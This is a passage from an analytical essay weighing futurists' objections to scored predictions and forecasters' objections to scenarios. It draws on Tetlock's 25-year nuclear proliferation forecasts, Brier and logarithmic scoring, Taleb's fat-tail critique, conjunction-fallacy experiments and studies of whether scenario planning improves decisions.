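Even if futurists have a self-interested reason to reject scored predictions, they may still be right to do so. They rely on five main arguments. People outside the profession, including political scientists and a former options trader, have made some of these arguments better than futurists have.

### The future does not exist

Dator's first law is that nobody can predict "the future", because it does not exist. Nothing has happened yet that could make a statement about an election in 2040 true or false, so there is no fact about the winner for anyone to know. People can also still change the result. As de Jouvenel wrote in *Political Science and Prevision*, "the future alone is sensitive to our actions".

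If the future could not be predicted because it does not yet exist, astronomers could not predict next year's eclipses to the second. Elections are harder to predict because they depend on choices that people have not yet made, which is a good reason to say "60%" instead of "will". That probability summarises evidence that exists today. To score the forecast, an organiser only needs to know whether the event happened by the date in the question.

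De Jouvenel came close to agreeing. *Futuribles* (de Jouvenel, 1965), a paper published by RAND, argues that there are rigorous ways of thinking about the future, even without a science of it. A collection of quotations, *Bertrand de Jouvenel* (2019), includes a passage from *The Art of Conjecture* in which he ridicules the idea that a formula could make the future known, but credits mathematics with making people aware of their assumptions. The collection also attributes to him a definition of conjecture as evaluating "the probabilities of things" as exactly as possible, but those words come from Jacob Bernoulli's 1713 treatise, a founding text of probability theory. De Jouvenel named *The Art of Conjecture*, a founding text of futures studies, after that treatise.

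A better version of the objection is that probabilities need a complete list of possible outcomes. Nobody has one for the world in 2040, but a single well-defined yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. People who decline to give a probability also still imply one when they act. Suppose a town refuses to spend £1 million on a wall that would prevent £20 million of flood damage. If money is the only consideration, the town is acting as though the chance of the flood is below 5%. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, agrees with Wendell Bell that anyone who recommends a policy is making a prediction.

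Some of the futurists' resistance is to the word "prediction". Bishop (1998), a futurist at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, reviewed Wendell Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies* and disagreed with Bell's broad use of the term. Bishop wanted to keep futurists' usual distinction between predicting and forecasting because it separates them from economists and demographers, whose forecasts he thought more absolute. But the distinction does not separate futurists from someone who gives an event a 40% chance. Dator and de Jouvenel have a good argument against claiming certainty, but it does not apply to probabilities.

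### A warning that works

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists in nuclear proliferation which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance on average. Iran had not tested a bomb by 2022, so a forecast of 52% gets a Brier penalty of 0.27. A casual guess of 10% would have got a penalty of 0.01.

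Governments spent much of that period sanctioning, inspecting and sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme, partly because people who knew the subject kept warning about it. If the warnings helped to stop the bomb, the score penalizes specialists for having persuaded someone. (These particular forecasts can't have had much effect, because Tetlock promised the forecasters anonymity and did not publish the 25-year results until 2023.)

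Asking for conditional forecasts repairs part of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist in 1997 thought Iran had a 70% chance of getting the bomb if other countries left it alone and a 30% chance if they put it under heavy pressure. Suppose she also thought heavy pressure was 45% likely. Her overall forecast would be

0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.52

An organiser who had asked for the separate forecasts would score her on the 30% once the pressure came and the bomb did not, and her penalty would fall from 0.27 to 0.09. The separate forecasts would also have been more useful to a government, because they show how much her probability of a bomb differed with and without pressure.

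But other countries did not leave Iran alone, so the organiser would have to cancel the 70% forecast. That forecast was the warning, and nobody would ever find out whether it was right. The forecaster could have said 99% without affecting her score.

The political scientist Paul Poast gives a real example in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. John Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to violence on a scale not seen since 1945. Critics count this as a failure, but Mearsheimer had written in a footnote that he was assuming NATO would dissolve, and NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate", but events never tested it, so Mearsheimer deserves neither a penalty nor credit.

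A conditional forecast can also mislead about causes. Suppose governments pressure only countries that are close to a bomb, and that pressure cuts those countries' chance of success from 60% to 40%. Of the countries that are far from a bomb, 5% succeed. An accurate forecaster who knows only whether a country will be pressured should say 40% if it will be and 5% if it won't. A careless reader would conclude that pressure spreads nuclear weapons, when in this example it prevents a third of the successes among pressured countries.

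Forecasters can instead account for the expected reaction in a single number. One of the 1997 forecasters wrote that Iran and its neighbours had the means to build a bomb, but that Israel and the United States were watching and would not make it easy. Accounting for the reaction improves the score but weakens the warning, because a reader who sees a low number may stop watching.

The objection that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts only matters when the forecast reaches people who can act on it and tells them something they did not know. An anonymous volunteer's forecast of a bond yield rarely does either. A published warning to a government may do both, and its Brier score is then a poor guide to whether it was worth giving. Most forecasts don't meet both conditions, so the objection doesn't justify leaving all forecasts unscored.

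### Waiting 25 years for a score

Futurists who work on horizons of 20 years or more face a long wait for a score, and past forecasts provide little usable evidence about accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He explains in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* why he learned so little from past forecasts.

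Many were too vague. A forecast of 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1967 somebody forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, but a study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started counting at 15. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few researchers had put the same questions to a comparison group, so there was no way to tell a difficult forecast from an easy one. As far as he could see, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had gone back to check them. (Japan's surveys are an exception.)

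All these faults come from how people wrote and kept their forecasts, so a careful organiser could avoid them. Tetlock had avoided most of them in a small side project, which he wrote up with Karvetski and colleagues as *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They say the article might never have existed without Muehlhauser's prodding.

Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 people in 1997, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Each time, the forecasters considered 21 candidates, mostly countries, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute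 on each country. Tetlock chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

Tetlock and his colleagues later calculated how well the forecasters discriminated between what happened and what did not. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that went nuclear is higher than a randomly chosen forecast for one that did not, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1.0 and a guesser 0.5.

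| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Discrimination measures only how the forecasts are ordered. Someone who gave 2% to every country that went nuclear and 1% to all the rest would score a perfect 1.0. The specialists' probabilities were much better than that. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea between 71% and 75% on average over 25 years, while the other forecasters gave them between 51% and 54%. The specialists' Brier score for the 25-year forecasts was about 0.05. Always forecasting "no change" would have scored 0.12, and someone who knew in advance that 12% of the answers would be yes, and said 12% every time, would have scored 0.105.

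These are good results from very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the lists to go nuclear by 2022. At the five-year range only Pakistan counts, and only for the 1997 forecasts, so the 0.98 mostly measures whether 11 specialists rated Pakistan above the other countries. A fall of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that specialists' accuracy hardly declines at longer ranges.

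Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters on their own subject. Poast concludes that "expertise appears overrated", although he is encouraged that both groups classified about 90% of cases correctly. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no" would have been right about 85% of the time on borders and about 92% of the time on proliferation, where specialists were right 96% of the time.

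Two other commentators tried to explain why the specialists did well on one subject and not the other. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Daniel Treisman thinks that expertise helps most when causes are regular, but not so regular that everybody can see them. Building a bomb has well-defined requirements, whereas borders move for too many local reasons to follow a regular pattern. Etel Solingen suggests that the non-specialists assumed any threatened country able to build a bomb would want one, and so overlooked sanctions and domestic politics. The forecasts fit Solingen's explanation fairly well, since the non-specialists gave six of the eight countries that the theory picks out as staying non-nuclear a higher chance of getting the bomb than the specialists did.

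Tetlock and his colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". When they rescored the forecasts as though Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they imagined an arms race across the Middle East, the lead shrank but did not disappear. Deciding what had happened also took judgement. The nine border changes and secessions they counted do not include East Timor's departure from Indonesia, although Indonesia was on the list, perhaps because most countries had never accepted that East Timor belonged to Indonesia.

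Some checks do not require any waiting. If the chance of an event is f in each period and stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% risk each year therefore adds up to 63% over a century, and a 10% risk over five years adds up to 41% over 25. A forecaster who says 10% for five years and 12% for 25 either expects the danger to fade quickly or has not thought about it. Tetlock's forecasters did raise their estimates for longer periods, but those who started at 10% or more mostly raised them too little. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. (This only tests whether forecasts are consistent, and real risks do not always stay constant.)

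The claim that nobody can score long-range forecasts is therefore false, though a score in 2050 won't help whoever pays for the forecast now. A forum post, *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, compares the long-range forecasts in one tournament to opinion polls. That comparison is fair until the questions resolve, and until then clients should treat the forecasts as they would a poll. Still, recording the forecasts takes almost no effort, and Tetlock's few hours of questioning produced better evidence on 25-year forecasts than anything Muehlhauser had found.

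### Small questions and extreme events

Tournament questions need clear answers within months, and they can't be too easy or too hard, because then everybody gets the same score. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers for the intelligence agencies' tournament aimed for events that experts thought between 10% and 90% likely. This is a sensible way to find good forecasters, but it leaves out the unlikely disasters that governments most need to think about.

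Poast praises Tetlock's long-range study but asks, "are these even the right type of predictions to be evaluating?" His complaint is about explanation. A good theory is an account of what would lead to each outcome, not a yes-or-no answer. A government told there is a 30% chance that Iran will go nuclear next year would much rather know whether easing sanctions would raise or lower that risk.

Poast's model of foresight is John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles made great privation and great risks to society unavoidable. Many people regard this as one of the best forecasts of the century, but a tournament could not have used it because Keynes gave no date or threshold. The forecast is famous because it came true, however, and Poast himself warns against choosing examples for that reason. Tetlock and his colleagues conceded that there is a "wide rigor-relevance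 gap" between what forecasting researchers offer and what specialists in world politics need. They would ask more conditional questions, but accept that the list of possible conditions is endless.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, makes a more mathematical objection. In 2022, he and his colleagues called the research on superforecasting a "masquerade" and argued that a tournament is the wrong tool for risks with fat tails, where a few extreme cases cause most of the damage.

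Wars are a useful example. In the simplest fat-tailed model, the chance that a war kills more than x people shrinks in proportion to x raised to the power −α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average death toll among wars that kill more than K people is then

K × α / (α − 1)

for any α above 1. If α is 3, wars that kill more than a million people kill 1.5 million on average. If α is 1.1, they kill 11 million. Two forecasters could hold these two views, agree that there is a 5% chance of a war that kills more than a million, and receive identical scores whatever happened. A government choosing how much to spend on preventing such a war would care a great deal about which of them was right. An organiser could add questions about wars that kill 10 million or 100 million, but it might take centuries to collect enough of those to compare the forecasters.

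Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournament was never meant to measure extreme risks, and that ordinary questions are still worth answering well. They compare Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away. They also note that in *The Black Swan* Taleb praised Tetlock's earlier scoring of experts, when it showed them to be badly calibrated.

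Their best point is that precaution requires probabilities too. Taleb and his colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous. Somebody has to decide which, or else anyone with a frightening story could stop a particle collider or a new crop. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate the choice with rough curves based on the tournament. A decision-maker raises the alarm whenever a forecast passes some level, and a lower level catches more real threats at the price of more false alarms:

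| Real threats caught | Harmless cases that cause an alarm, ordinary forecasters | Harmless cases that cause an alarm, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

Better forecasters cause fewer false alarms at every level of caution, so a government can improve its forecasting and be more cautious at the same time. But their advantage is smallest in the bottom row, the level of caution Taleb wants from governments when a threat could ruin everyone. A government that insists on catching 99% of threats will spend most of its time responding to false alarms, whoever does the forecasting.

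Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had yet tested how far it would fall. Taleb and Tetlock tried to reconcile their views in a joint 2013 paper, an attempt that Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe as a failure.

The long-range study illustrates Taleb's worry. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation specialists said 11% on average and the others 18%. No one did, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions against 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky, because there is only one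 outcome to judge by. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the true risk might have been 5% a year or practically nothing.

They suggest replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score for catastrophes. A forecaster who gave probability f receives a penalty of −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. When the event happens, the Brier penalty is close to 1 for both a 1% forecast and a 0.01% forecast. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, so the logarithmic score penalizes dismissing a real danger much more heavily. This improves the incentive but provides no feedback, because the penalty comes only after the catastrophe, and human extinction would leave nobody to apply it.

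Taleb is right that a good record on short-term questions gives a client little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of an extreme event. His argument is a weaker reason for futurists not to score the many ordinary claims their clients rely on. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if briefers had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers could show their past accuracy.

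### Does a number close off the alternatives?

The futurists' remaining argument is about how predictions affect their audience. If a minister hears that an outcome is 80% likely, the department may plan for it and stop looking for ways to get a different one. Asking the question may narrow the discussion even before anybody answers it, because people argue about the event it names. The *General Presentation* of Futuribles, the centre that grew out of de Jouvenel's project, recommends exploring several futures to show decision-makers where they have room for manoeuvre. Bishop thinks predictions give a false sense of certainty and that some clients, perhaps most, prefer them anyway.

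Futurists usually assert that asking for probabilities limits the options people consider, without offering an experiment to show it. A researcher could test this by asking some groups for probabilities and others for stories, then comparing the options they thought of and the choices they made. The evidence from forecasters is indirect. In Tetlock's long-range study, 65% of the answers were zero, but this may partly reflect the scale rather than a failure of imagination, because the scale went up in steps of 10% and Tetlock had told people to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%. The forecasters also expected too few border changes, as the futurists' argument would suggest, but too much nuclear proliferation.

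Some evidence points the other way. Superforecasters who thought of more explanations did better on the question about Yasser Arafat's remains. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute defends forecasts of war on similar grounds, arguing that making one forces analysts to set out their assumptions and consider what would follow from different ones. But these are people who enjoy forecasting or do it for a living. A minister who sees only the final number doesn't go through that process, so the futurists' objections could apply to audiences but not to forecasters. Presenting the reasons and the less likely outcomes along with the number would be an obvious precaution.

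Wendell Bell thought that futurists could combine imagination with testing. He used to introduce himself to strangers with astounding forecasts about new technology, roughly as Dator's second law recommends. In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, Bell (2005) recalls that most of them wondered whether he was a creative thinker or "some kind of a kook". He gave this up and instead began by pointing out that people already think about the future when they choose a house or a daughter's college.

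Bell also had an ethical reason for wanting tests. He thought that because futurists hope people will act on their visions, they have a special obligation not to encourage futile or harmful action. He liked to quote Richard Henshel's remark that a futures conference attracts more frauds and phonies than any other kind of meeting, but also produces more important ideas. To get the ideas without the frauds, Bell wanted to try hard to refute futurists' claims with logic and evidence, and to accept provisionally those that survived. He warned that academic colleagues would otherwise be right to dismiss the whole field as nonsense.

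*Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* attributes part of the field's low standing to Hempel's idea that prediction and explanation share a structure. Bell's standard was looser than the one futurists had learned to fear. He asked only that a prediction be presumptively true, so a futurist whose prediction failed could still have been right to make it.

A single outcome can refute only a claim of certainty. This is fair to anyone who makes a single uncertain claim, but it is also the weak point in Bell's proposal. His test can catch a futurist who is wrongly certain, but not one who is regularly too confident. To detect regular overconfidence, someone has to collect many of the futurist's claims, put numbers on them and add up the errors.

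## Are the forecasters' objections to scenarios sound?

Forecasters think scenarios encourage a kind of overconfidence that Bell's test would miss. They argue that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, and that people who work through several scenarios can end up with worse probability estimates than they started with. They also complain that much foresight work is too vague to prove wrong. Futurists reply that they write scenarios to change how people think and plan, and a few researchers have tried to find out whether scenarios do that.

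### A better story with a lower probability

Suppose a scenario for 2035 has six steps. Electric lorries become cheaper than diesel ones, hauliers switch, income from fuel tax collapses, the government charges drivers by the mile, drivers block the motorways, and the government falls. Each step has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened, so each sounds probable. The chance of the whole story is

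0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

A seventh step with the same chance would lower it to 8%, though readers might find the longer story more convincing.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this effect in July 1982 on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together (Tversky and Kahneman 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*). The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every case where both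 events happen.

Nobody in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Clients usually see scenarios the same way. They read a story that includes an invasion, and nobody asks them about the diplomatic break on its own.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both, and that the higher probability of the first then raises their estimate of the second. They found evidence that causal links matter when they asked students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the question asked about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, only 29% made the mistake. Scenario planners look for causal links when they check that a story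 is coherent, so the stories they judge plausible tend to contain the kind of detail that misleads people about probability.

Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Global Business Network, raised another problem with plausibility at Tetlock's 2015 master class. He remarked that scenarios have to be plausible, while "reality has no such restraint".

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to this line of research, arguing that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, the share fell to 25%, and to 11% when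 students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. People can therefore avoid the mistake when they have to count the parts. But a hundred versions of 1983 are harder to picture than a hundred men, and scenario workshops that avoid numbers give participants no reason to try.

The Istanbul result also has limits, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and warned that the problems could not show how common such errors are. They also saw a use for detail. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is less likely to come true than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful to someone setting a budget. A foreign ministry likewise can't rehearse its response to "a diplomatic crisis" without deciding what the crisis is about. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using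 them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

They added a second reason for that, which gets less attention. A story follows one path, so it suits outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works. Failure can come from many directions, each of them unlikely. If a project has ten parts and each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is

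1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A planning team could write ten stories of failure, find each one far-fetched, and miss a 40% risk.

### Canada at 158%

Scenario consultants tell clients that imagining unfamiliar futures will cure them of overconfidence. Tetlock tested this claim on the political experts in his long study and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them think through many ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006).

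Reasonable people can easily assign probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In an invented example, an expert starts by giving Canada a 25% chance of breaking up and a 75% chance of staying together. She then considers four different ways it could break up, such as Quebec leaving alone or Alberta drifting towards the United States. Once she has pictured each one, she gives it a 20% chance. The four add up to 80%, and with the 75% for staying together her total is 155%. To match her first forecast, the four would have to average about 6% each, which can seem too low for a plausible story.

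She could scale down all her probabilities in proportion so that they add up to 100%. But the break-up would then have a 52% chance (80 divided by 155), about twice her original figure, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

The scenario exercise led Tetlock's best forecasters, the eclectic foxes, to inflate their probabilities more than the single-minded hedgehogs did. Steve LeCompte notes in a review of the book that specialists were worse affected than people outside their own subject. Stories of change had a stronger effect than stories in which things stayed the same, and more detail made the problem worse. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes let the stories change their minds, as scenario consultants hope people will, and moved towards the relative weights they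 had given the scenarios.

The evidence that the exercises made the forecasts less accurate is weaker. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blogger's summary of the book, reports that the foxes' scores got worse and the hedgehogs' did not change, but LeCompte calls the evidence limited. The experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, such as the break-up of Canada. The total of 158% was an error regardless of the outcome, but an expert who raised the chance of a break-up may have understood Canada quite well, since Quebec's voters rejected independence by just over one percentage point in 1995.

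Scholars disagree about how much incoherence matters. Tetlock told his master class that nobody can check forecasts of very rare events against outcomes, but that forecasters can at least make sure they never rate part of a set of events as more likely than the whole. The political scientist Robert Axelrod answered that someone could fail such a test and "still be pretty good". Tetlock thought it was at least worth trying to push people towards consistency.

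He and his colleagues on the Good Judgment Project had already tried it on more ordinary questions during the intelligence agencies' tournament, by teaching scenario thinking together with the rules of probability. Forecasters learned to imagine new futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to make the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 100%. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies in which this kind of training improved Brier scores. Because the lessons were taught together, it's unclear from these studies whether imagining futures helped or the warnings about it did. The paper also cites work on a "scenario-dilution effect", in which a second scenario pushes people's forecasts too far away from the first one.

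The forecasters' complaint is sound for scenario exercises that don't check participants' probabilities. A facilitator could fix much of the problem by asking for the probabilities at the end and adding them up.

### Marking the year 2000

Vague language is useful to a forecaster who might be wrong. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction has not come true can also argue that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually.

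Yet stories about the future usually contain implicit forecasts that outsiders can identify. In December 2015 Wicke and colleagues had 40 students at a Turkish university brainstorm what might follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students wrote scenarios, and nobody asked them to predict anything. Turkey acted a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the claims in each student's first scenario against six months of news. Some scenarios contained no forecasts and one contained 17. On average, 45% of a student's forecasts came true, though the researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they found no evidence for it, and they had no comparison group. Some claims were almost impossible to get wrong. One student wrote that the ban "might affect unemployment rate", without saying whether it would rise or fall.

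The most famous futurists have faced a similar test. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts grade the hundred innovations listed in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, on a five-point scale, then averaged the grades. The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. It gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. It judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications accurate, but no more than 50% in any other field.

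Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers two readings. They may have expected 90–95 of the hundred to happen, or they may only have agreed that most had a good chance, say 65% to 90%. He prefers the first reading because the same book has a second list of 25 items, which Kahn and Wiener described as less likely and as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning chances from 17% to 83%. The hundred must then have been above 83%.

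Either way they were overconfident. If they had put 90% on every item and 45 had come true, their average Brier score would have been

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

and at 65% on every item it would have been 0.29. Saying "fifty-fifty" a hundred times would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser points out, though, that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell how hard the list was. The wording was also a problem. Albright's judges agreed about satellite broadcasting, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

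The futurist Andy Hines scored the list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% were close. He had gone back to the list because the result surprised him. He had previously put the accuracy of his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% accuracy for his own. Neither of those two figures comes from an independent panel, which may explain part of the gap.

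Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, had already reached a similar result for an earlier period. He compared Americans' predictions about technology with what followed, and fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a problem for scenarios, which are mostly about effects. In the lorry scenario, for example, the transport ministry would care more about the fuel tax and the blocked motorways than about the price of batteries.

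These researchers could score only the lists. Kahn and Wiener also described several alternative worlds, but no panel could give those a percentage, because Kahn and Wiener never said how likely each one was. Critics are right that nobody can score such stories as they stand, but they are wrong if they think futurists never make claims definite enough to check.

### Evidence that scenarios work

Many futurists would call this scoring beside the point. An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) describes scenarios as a way to free up creative thinking. The writer recalls an exercise in Geneva that included a financial crisis, and maintains that the exercise mattered because it showed how narrow people's thinking about the future can be, not because the crisis turned out to be a good guess. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) makes the more cautious case that thinking about possibilities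 instead of probabilities can avoid some errors of judgement but introduces others, such as fixing on one scenario or being carried away by exotic and emotional ones.

If scenarios are tools for thinking, researchers can test whether people think better after using them. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar and one of the method's main advocates, ran such experiments in the early 1990s. He asked students for ranges they were confident would contain an uncertain quantity, and found that building scenarios generally led them to widen their ranges. This is probably an improvement for most people, who tend to be overconfident, as Brown's students at UCLA were. But a wider range is better only for people whose ranges were too narrow, and width alone does not show that the new range is in the right place.

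Schoemaker thought that scenarios work because people find detailed stories too believable, which offsets their overconfidence in the outcome they expect. If so, he and Tetlock were measuring the same effect, in which a vivid story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely. This helps a manager who has never considered the outcome, but worsens the forecast of a fox who had already given it about the right weight.

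In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment with management students in which scenario planning reduced the influence of framing (whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses) and improved the quality of decisions. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a consultant's case study. But the students were doing a classroom exercise and did not face the consequences of their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether those decisions would have turned out well.

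Studies of real firms can follow the results for longer. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum assessed how much foresight each of 70 firms needed in 2008 and how much it was doing, then looked at profits in 2015. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of more than a hundred books and articles for the US foreign policy reform group fp21, reports that firms whose foresight matched their needs had an average profitability of 16%. Firms one level below their needs averaged 10%, as did firms one level above.

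Seven years is a long test, but the firms chose their own level of foresight. A well-run company may both judge correctly how much foresight it needs and make more money for unrelated reasons, such as better products. The study also gives little support to the idea that more foresight is always better, since firms that did too much earned no more than firms that did too little.

The rest of the evidence Scherer collected is weaker. One team surveyed 66 large firms and concluded that using foresight was associated with using it in strategy. Scherer compares this to discovering that patients given penicillin have penicillin in their blood. Many case studies come from advocates, and some researchers also work as foresight consultants. Workshop organizers have tended to evaluate their workshops by counting publications and asking participants whether they were satisfied.

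A few researchers have followed up on scenario exercises to see what they changed. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships and 62% credited it with new behaviour, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy. Participants in a 1997 scenario exercise for New Zealand's health service recalled twenty years later that everyone had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. By contrast, a review of the US Coast Guard's programme concluded that some of the planning from its 1998 exercise helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of 2001. Unlike the others, the Coast Guard has repeated its exercises for more than two decades, and over a thousand of its staff have taken part.

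In workshops on infrastructure, participants changed their opinions of particular investments according to how useful each one was in the scenario they had worked on. Someone who works through a future with a lot of freight will think better of railways, whether or not that future is likely, so the choice of scenarios strongly affects the result. Clients rarely know how the organisers made that choice.

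The colleague who introduces Scherer's review for fp21 calls the lack of evidence "a yellow light, not a red one". Scherer himself acknowledges that forecasters can prove their methods improve accuracy but have little proof that more accurate forecasts lead to better policy. Both groups want credit for better decisions, but neither has done much to measure whether decisions improve.

### Futurists argue about theory

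Some futurists have themselves asked for better tests. In *Futures & Foresight Science* in 2021, Fergnani and Chermack criticised their field's resistance to scientific theory. A theory in this sense explains why a method works, so futurists can test one without predicting the future. For example, someone might propose that writing several scenarios makes managers less overconfident because it makes other outcomes easier to imagine. Researchers could test that now with two groups of managers, even if nobody can say anything reliable about 2050. Futurists who reject the testing of theories because the future is unknowable are therefore mistaken, since these theories are about their methods.

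One reply, from Cairns, was a manifesto against "hegemony", the dominance of one way of theorising about scenarios over the others. It recalls the Mankind 2000 manifesto's complaint that a few powerful groups were defining the future for everyone, and it has some force when people disagree about what a workshop is for. Villagers in Mali may value new friendships over better predictions, and no experiment can show that they are mistaken. But a consultant who promises a company better decisions is making a causal claim, and the company is entitled to ask for evidence.

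David Mandel, who had scored Canadian intelligence forecasts, took Fergnani and Chermack's side. He argued that the field needs "fierce competition in the marketplace of ideas", in which scientists challenge its non-scientists and win. Gerard Hodgkinson, a management scholar, agreed that the field needs theory but doubted that argument would be enough. He thought many practitioners see scientific methods as a threat to their professional identity, so appeals to good research will fail until somebody deals with the emotions and politics involved.

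James Derbyshire, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Dilek Önkal then argued for controlled experiments, using scenario planning as their example. Dhami, Belton and Önkal had also worked on the study of the Turkish students. Experiments address the main weakness of the evidence from firms and workshops, that organisations decide for themselves whether to use scenarios. If a researcher assigns people to scenario planning at random, good management can't explain why they do better.

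Their article drew several commentaries. Ahti Salo wrote about the limits of experimental research on scenario planning, and Shardul Phadnis wanted experimenters to take account of conditions in real organisations so that their results would apply there. Applying the results is a serious difficulty, because a two-hour session with students is very different from scenario planning in a company, which can take months, involves people with rival interests, and is meant to bring benefits years later.

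A field experiment could have all of them. A health service with 60 similar hospitals could choose 30 at random to plan with scenarios, give the other 30 the same amount of time and money for ordinary planning, and compare how they cope with the next epidemic or budget cut. But it would have to decide beforehand what counts as coping, then wait for one of these events.

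## Can a scenario carry a probability?

Scenario planners who follow Shell's approach usually say that a scenario can't carry a probability, and they judge it by its plausibility instead. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) quotes with approval Wendell Bell's view that all futurists use scenarios in some form, so a rule about scenarios affects most of the profession.

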